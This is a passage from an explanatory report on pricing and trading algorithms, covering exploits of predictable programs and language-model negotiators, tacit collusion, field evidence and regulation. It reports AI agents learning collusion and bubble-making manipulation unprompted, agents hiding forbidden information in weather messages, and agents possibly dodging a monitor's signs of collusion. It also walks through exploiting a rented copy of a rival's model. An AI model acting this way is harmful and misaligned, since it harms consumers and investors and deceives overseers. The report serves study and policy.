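A program that beats experts can therefore still lose to a dedicated attacker. A match against experts mostly tests the program in situations that arise between good players, while an attacker can also search positions that no good player would choose, and can practise until it finds a weakness. In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect equilibrium strategy would pass both tests. Existing programs only approximate one, and their errors can be very large in positions that rarely arise in self-play or against humans.

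### When a market gives an attacker the same chance

The attackers in these experiments had a target that didn't change, and they could practise on it as often as they liked at almost no cost. Markets differ greatly in how far they offer the same conditions:

| What the attacker needs | Markets that come close | Markets that don't |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed strategy | A trading program that its owner rarely updates | Firms that change their rules after an unusual loss |
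| Many trials | A program that answers ten orders a second allows a million trials in 28 hours | A shop that changes prices hourly would take 114 years |
| Cheap trials | Small orders, or conversations with a sales agent that commit the buyer to nothing | Auctions for spectrum licences |
| A copy to practise on | Agents built on language models that anyone can rent | Private software that reveals little about itself |

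Exploiting a simple target takes far fewer than a million trials. The Q-learning sellers described earlier respond only to the last two prices, so once one has finished training, a rival has at most 225 reactions to learn. The rival could map the ones that matter within weeks, even by trying only one price an hour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's best-response calculations suggest that exploiting these reactions would be profitable. Part of the gain would come from well-timed price cuts, so customers may benefit when one seller exploits another.

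Two Norwegian day traders found a weakness of this kind in a broker's automated trading program. They worked out how it would react to their orders and used this to make money. Prosecutors charged them with market manipulation, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

A trader can profit from a program whose pricing is predictable. Suppose a program sells a share for $10.00 and buys it back for $9.90, and raises both prices by 5 cents after every purchase, however small. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $10.00, then makes nine more purchases of one share each. The program now buys at $10.40, so the trader sells everything back and makes about $400. A program that raised its prices in proportion to the number of shares bought would have barely reacted to the nine small orders.

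The trader doesn't need a sophisticated strategy, because the flaw is in a rule that never changes. Buying one share and immediately selling it as a test would lose only 5 cents in this example, so a thousand tests would cost about $50.

### Bargaining with a predictable language model

Language-model negotiators may be easier to exploit than trading programs, because a firm can often rent the model behind another firm's agent and practice against it in private. The firm won't know the agent's exact instructions, but the Go attacks suggest that a weakness in one system can carry over to similar ones.

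Suppose a product costs a seller $60. In rehearsals, the seller's agent quotes three prices to a copy of the buyer's model, a hundred times each:

| Price | Share of offers the buyer accepts | Seller's average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 100% | $20.00 |
| $90 | 80% | $24.00 |
| $95 | 50% | $17.50 |

The seller should ask for $90. It doesn't need to reason better than the buyer, since even a generally more capable buyer could lose out if it accepts offers by a predictable rule. If the buyer sometimes broke off talks over a high price, or learned from earlier deals, the rehearsals would help the seller less.

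Existing models have habits that an opponent could exploit, such as accepting most deals without a counteroffer in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, or trusting a rival to keep to an agreed price in Vending-Bench Arena. Neither case involved a deliberate search for a best response, so a dedicated attacker might gain more.

The same pattern makes unequal bargains hard to notice. An exploited poker player can count its losses, but a buyer who pays $90 for something worth $100 to it still gains $10, and may never learn that the seller would have accepted $65.

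### Misleading investors who follow trends

Financial markets contain many predictable traders, and learning programs can find some of them without instructions. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) put programs into a simulated market, modelled on a real one, where past information partly predicted returns. The programs behaved broadly like an ideal investor who knew exactly how the market worked, though their results were sometimes worse.

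One predictable group is *positive-feedback investors*, or trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues argued in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* that well-informed speculators may do better by buying first and letting trend followers push the price higher. Economists used to assume that these speculators would trade against trend followers and so keep prices close to their true value.

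Suppose a share is worth $100. Each share that someone buys raises the price by 1 cent, and each share that someone sells lowers it by 1 cent. Trend followers buy 100 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous period:

| Period | Speculators | Trend followers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 200 shares | Do nothing | $102 |
| 2 | Wait | Buy 200 shares | $104 |
| 3 | Sell 200 shares | Buy 200 shares | $104 |

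If everyone trades at the price shown for the period, the speculators make $2 a share, or $400. The trend followers own 400 shares bought at $104, and they stand to lose $1,600 when the price returns to $100. The scheme works only if trend followers react strongly enough. If they had bought only 50 shares per dollar, the price would have been $103 in period 2 and $101.50 in period 3, and the speculators would have lost money.

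*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes research into whether several AI speculators would learn to do this together. The simulated market contains trend followers, investors with limited ability to correct prices, and a few informed speculators. Knowledge at Wharton presented the work to a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

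The speculators face two obstacles. Once the price is far above the true value, each of them wants to sell before the others push it down. And if someone spoils the plan before a large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish them, whereas an ordinary cartel can threaten to end a steady stream of high profits.

Dou and colleagues' earlier trading programs recorded how well each order had worked in each situation. The new ones also plan, by anticipating how today's trades will affect later prices. Goldstein, who worked on both projects, explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that after good news the programs buy together and push the price above the share's new value, then gradually sell as it comes back down. They can do the same in reverse after bad news. The programs don't communicate, and nobody has told them to manipulate the market.

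According to Dou, the programs support this plan with rules triggered by price movements, like the punishments in the earlier trading study but more complicated. When trend followers react strongly, the programs settle on strategies that create bubbles and make prices much more volatile. The speculators are then both colluding with each other and exploiting the trend followers.

Goldstein considers such simulations a quite credible guide to real markets, because algorithms, unlike people, have no information about whether they are in an experiment. That removes one common problem with laboratory studies, but the simulated market also has to resemble the real one. Real trend followers might change their strategy or run out of money after several bubbles. The programs might also fail to coordinate with unfamiliar rivals, as Q-learning sellers usually did. The study is good evidence that planning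 programs can learn such manipulation, but weaker evidence that they will do so on a real exchange.

It is also unclear whether people will usually be the victims. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, fears that AI agents will learn how people think and respond, but that people won't be able to understand or predict the agents. Goldstein reports that early theoretical work often suggests the opposite. People may have information that isn't in the market data, even if algorithms are better at learning from prices.

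The Go attacks suggest that people may not need to fully understand an AI opponent to exploit it. It took a computer to find the ring trap, but once people had seen it, they could explain it to each other and use it to beat KataGo, whose judgement is still far beyond any human player's.

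## What has happened in real markets, and which rules and designs reduce the risk?

Researchers who built poker programs have founded companies that sell their methods to businesses or trade on stock exchanges. These companies have published little about how their agents behave, so the best evidence on automated pricing comes from petrol stations, online shops and rented flats. Most of the software in those markets is much simpler than Pluribus.

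### Poker technology in business and finance

Tuomas Sandholm, who built Pluribus with Noam Brown, founded two companies with exclusive licences to technology from his university laboratory. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Strategic Machine applies the technology to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot applies it to defence and intelligence. Strategic Machine also offers it for pricing, finance and auctions. In *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon*, Simonite (2019) describes Strategy Robot's intended uses in war games and military planning.

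Pluribus contains much of the same technology. Its makers agreed to keep its poker-specific code out of defence work but may use it for anything else. These descriptions list fields of use but no customers or results, so outsiders can't tell whether any firm has used the technology to set a price or place a bid.

A clearer case in finance is EquiLibre, which three former DeepMind researchers founded in Prague in 2022. Two of them had helped create DeepStack, an early program that beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. In late 2023 EquiLibre agreed to work exclusively with Tower Research Capital, a New York trading firm, according to Bloomberg News' *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research* (2024). By July 2026 the company said its reinforcement-learning agents were trading billions of dollars a day on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq markets, according to Tech.eu's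 *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026).

Martin Schmid, one of the three founders, told Bloomberg News that financial data are too noisy for learning methods from games to work without changes. The team needed more than a year to build a prototype.

The figure of billions of dollars a day is trading volume, so it doesn't show how much the agents earn or from whom. Tower's chief investment officer would say only that the algorithms suit a variety of assets. An agent that only predicts prices would have little in common with Pluribus, but one that anticipates other traders' reactions would have much more. EquiLibre hasn't said publicly which description fits its agents better.

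### What pricing software does

Researchers have studied the effects of pricing software in several markets, but the software differs greatly:

| Market | How the software chooses a price | Does it learn from results? |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations | Uses past prices, sales, costs and rivals' prices | Yes, according to its sellers |
| Amazon sellers | Follows a rule that the seller picks from a menu | No |
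| Large online pharmacies and shops | Reacts quickly to rivals' prices | The pattern fits a fixed rule |
| US rented flats | Recommends rents using data from competing landlords | Possibly, but the main concern is the shared data |

Only the petrol software clearly resembles a game-playing agent, and it learned from real sales instead of self-play.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change immediately, so that drivers can compare prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

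Stations didn't disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

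Stations that buy software may also have better managers, who could raise profits even without it. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise software for all its stations, whatever the quality of the local manager. Using this method, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

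The effect depended on local competition. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than where none had. In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimate the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Stations with no rival in their postcode had no significant increase. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, those stations should have benefited too, so the result suggests that it weakened competition.

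In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. The stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues infer that the programs learned undercutting would be unprofitable. Tran and Yu's language models similarly learned to match price cuts when they trained against a rival that often cheated.

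This is the best field evidence that learning software can lead to tacit collusion, but the explanation is uncertain. Staff or vendors gradually changing the settings could also explain the year's delay. Harrington (2024) names one vendor, a2i Systems, whose software many German stations adopted, so neighbouring stations may have had the same supplier, and its design choices could have weakened competition. The field study observed only ordinary price changes, so it can't show that a deliberate price cut would have lost money.

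### Simple rules on Amazon

Software can raise prices without learning. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) uses data from a company that automates pricing for Amazon sellers. A typical rule slightly undercuts the cheapest rival until the price reaches a minimum. A *resetting* rule then returns to a high price, which the seller hopes rivals will follow.

The software increased competition at first. When sellers started to use it, their own prices fell by 17% and market prices by about 10%. Sellers then found a way to soften that competition with resetting rules. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

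Suppose two sellers start at $30 and undercut each other by 10 cents at a time. If they continue down to $20 before returning to $30, their average price is about $25. If one of them goes back to $30 whenever the price reaches $29, the average is about $29.50. Customers see constant price cuts in both cases, but more frequent price increases in the second.

Musolff's model predicts that the average price over such a cycle will be the monopoly price. These cycles look like the ones that Klein's Q-learning programs learned, but here people designed the rules. The cycles were fairly rare, even among products with at least one seller using repricing software.

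For *Algorithms in the Wild*, Bramante ran a field experiment with a custom repricing program on an online marketplace. The commercial programs it encountered were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could act collusively under some conditions.

Coordination between sellers can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) combines Amazon data with simulations in which learning programs chose both prices and advertising. When searching took customers a lot of effort, the programs could settle on prices below the competitive level. If all sellers spend less competing for adverts, their costs fall, and they can pass some of the saving on to customers. Researchers who look only at prices could miss this kind of collusion.

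### How a faster seller can raise everyone's prices

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the retailer that changed prices daily charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the two that changed them weekly charged about 30% more.

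A slow seller has less reason to cut its price if a fast one will respond before the cut wins many customers. For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

12 − its own price + 0.8 × its rival's price.

If they choose prices at the same time, each charges $10 in equilibrium. If one chooses first and the other always makes its best response, both prices rise:

| | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
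|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose together | $10.00 | $10.00 | $100 | $100 |
| Second seller reacts | $12.35 | $10.94 | $104 | $120 |

The first seller raises its price because it knows that the second will respond with a smaller increase. The second seller charges less and earns more than the first, as the fastest retailers probably did. The second seller makes no threat and always sets the price that is best for it at the time, so this isn't tacit collusion.

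Brown and MacKay fitted a more detailed model to the retailers' prices and market shares. In this model, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced the benefit customers got from the market by 4%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how customers choose between shops.

Sellers can buy a speed advantage. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown noted that Repricer.com charged $249 a month to react within 90 seconds, or $79 to change prices hourly. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that such an advantage is in some respects a more serious threat than collusion because a single firm can cause the harm.

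Equal speed wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Brown and MacKay show that if every seller commits to an automatic reaction, simple rules based on rivals' prices can support even the monopoly price. Badly chosen rules can also send prices out of control. One Amazon bookseller set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually reached almost $24 million.

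### Rental software and shared data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, the company's YieldStar program collected data on occupancy, lease renewals and the actual rents of competing landlords. Landlords using it had an advantage similar to that of a poker player who can see the other hands, except that several competitors shared it.

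Shared software can also change whose profit a recommendation maximises. Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $2,000 a month each. If a $50 increase drove away three tenants, the landlord would lose $6,000 a month in rent from them and gain $4,850 from the other 97, a net loss of $1,150. But if one of the three moved to a building whose landlord used the same software, that landlord would gain $2,000 a month, and the two landlords together would be $850 better off.

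Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested whether rents reflected this kind of joint calculation. They combined records of which management companies used the software with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They estimated how tenants chose between buildings and compared the observed rents with different models of landlords' behaviour.

The data favoured a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit. This raised rents by an average of $25 a month across 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year. The software also made rents more responsive, lowering them in downturns and raising them in recoveries, so not all of its effects were harmful.

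The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that almost a quarter of rented flats in multifamily buildings used a RealPage algorithm. It tried to separate the cost of coordination from the benefits of more responsive rents, and put that cost at $70 a month for flats in buildings with the software, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing*. The two estimates cover different years, but the size of the gap between them shows how uncertain the cost is.

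Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer a reason for the smaller estimate in a PYMNTS article. When the second building is nearly full, it can't take many of the first building's tenants, so the landlords gain less from coordinating.

It is also hard to distinguish coordination from better information. A landlord who learns that demand is strong may raise the rent even while competing with other landlords. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to tell the two apart and warn against treating shared data as proof of price-fixing. Neither explanation requires a program that learned to punish rivals, so the rental studies provide little evidence about game-playing agents.

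### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities look for communication between firms because high prices have many possible causes and managers' plans to reward and punish each other exist only in their heads. In most countries, a firm can therefore lawfully install pricing software on its own, even if prices rise after its rivals do the same.

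The CMA's statement of March 2026 explains how this applies to different uses of software in the UK. Firms can break the law without forming an explicit cartel like the poster sellers' or even contacting each other, for example by exchanging confidential information through a shared supplier. If separate programs merely react to each other predictably, the ban applies only where there is an agreement or a *concerted practice*, a looser form of coordination between firms.

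The CMA can avoid this limit by opening a market investigation, which allows it to impose remedies for coordination without establishing whether the firms had any understanding. Few of the experiments on learning programs would give a prosecutor evidence of an agreement, but the experiments could help an authority decide which markets to investigate.

McQuade (2025) argues that existing American antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with rental software either, and that new laws should target the features that cause harm. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested that if evidence of harm grew, the law could require firms accused of breaking competition rules to prove that their algorithms had not contributed.

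### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, most new rules deal with shared software. The Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and to train its models on that data only when it is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that limited rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

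Guests accused several Las Vegas hotels of using the same pricing software to keep prices high. A federal appeals court ruled against the guests in August 2025, finding that the hotels' separate decisions to license the software did not in themselves restrain competition.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data. It bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy and bans pressuring another firm to adopt the method's recommendations. Two shops that independently rent the same language model might meet the definition of a shared method, but a court would still have to find a conspiracy or pressure.

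New York went further for housing and, since December 2025, has barred landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords and recommends a price. Popular Information reported that San Francisco and Philadelphia passed bans in 2024, with fines of $1,000 per violation in San Francisco.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its software. But the guidelines' position on control doesn't change which pricing is illegal.

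None of these rules clearly covers two agents that see only public prices and learn to keep them high. The CMA discusses this possibility, but its examples of autonomous agents come from experiments. It also warns that agents may communicate secretly. In one experiment, agents instructed not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in messages about the weather.

The CMA advises firms to test how different prompts affect prices and to consider adding instructions against collusion. It can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover and offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Firms that confess to sharing confidential information through an algorithm can now apply for leniency.

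### Designing markets that reward price cuts

Authorities can also test programs before firms use them. Clark and Ershov suggest simulating a rival's price cut and flagging any program that punishes it, much as Tran and Yu did. This test would miss programs that keep prices high without punishing price cuts, but an audit of regret might catch them.

Market organisers can act without proving collusion. An auctioneer can tell losing bidders the winning bid. Doing this made simple learning programs compete in first-price auctions. An online marketplace can show customers the cheapest seller first.

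Rewarding the cheapest seller may not be enough to prevent collusion. Suppose a marketplace shows only the cheaper of two sellers of the same product, and they share the sales if their prices are equal. Ivaldi and colleagues' formula for identical products implies that the threat of a price war can still keep prices high if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5.

Now suppose the marketplace protects the first seller to cut its price. It stays the only seller on display for T periods, earning almost the whole monopoly profit instead of half, as long as it doesn't raise its price again. Keeping the high price pays only if

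δ^T ≥ 0.5.

If δ is 0.95, as in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, protection for 14 periods makes the price cut profitable. The rule delays punishment, as would a rival that was slow to notice the cut. But during those periods, customers can't see a better offer from the other seller.

Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest tested rules of this type in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. In the simulations, low prices could require rules that considered past behaviour and favoured some sellers over others. This fits the evidence from Amazon, where a cheap offer usually gets the most prominent position but some sellers still cycle between high and low prices.

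### Published rules with penalties

Penalties have worked better than a written ban against collusion between language-model agents. *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, tested pairs of models that could collude by each specialising in a different product. It compared markets with no rule, markets where the prompt prohibited collusion, and markets with published penalties.

In the last group, a separate program watched for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a firm. Firms that returned to more competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

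The reasoning is the same as for any fine. Cheating the rules doesn't pay if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion.

If collusion earns an extra $100 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $400.

The researchers scored each market from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated it was than a competitive market would be. They ran each condition 90 times, across six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

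| | No rule | Written ban | Published penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the score for all six combinations. The ban had inconsistent effects, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, by contrast, telling two GPT-5 Mini sellers to avoid collusion lowered their prices almost to cost. A firm that adds such an instruction needs to test its effect.

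The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 markets. It also sent firms a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to recover it. This advice was much more specific than the written ban, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect on collusion from that of the fines.

The penalties also targeted nearly the same signs that the researchers used to score collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder in other ways. Their total profits fell 16%, which suggests a real change, but the fines probably account for part of the drop.

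The researchers could allow for efficient specialisation because they knew every firm's costs and could calculate what competition would look like. A real authority would have to estimate that benchmark, and could end up fining firms for concentrating on what they make most cheaply. In most countries, it would also need a new law to impose fines without evidence of an agreement.
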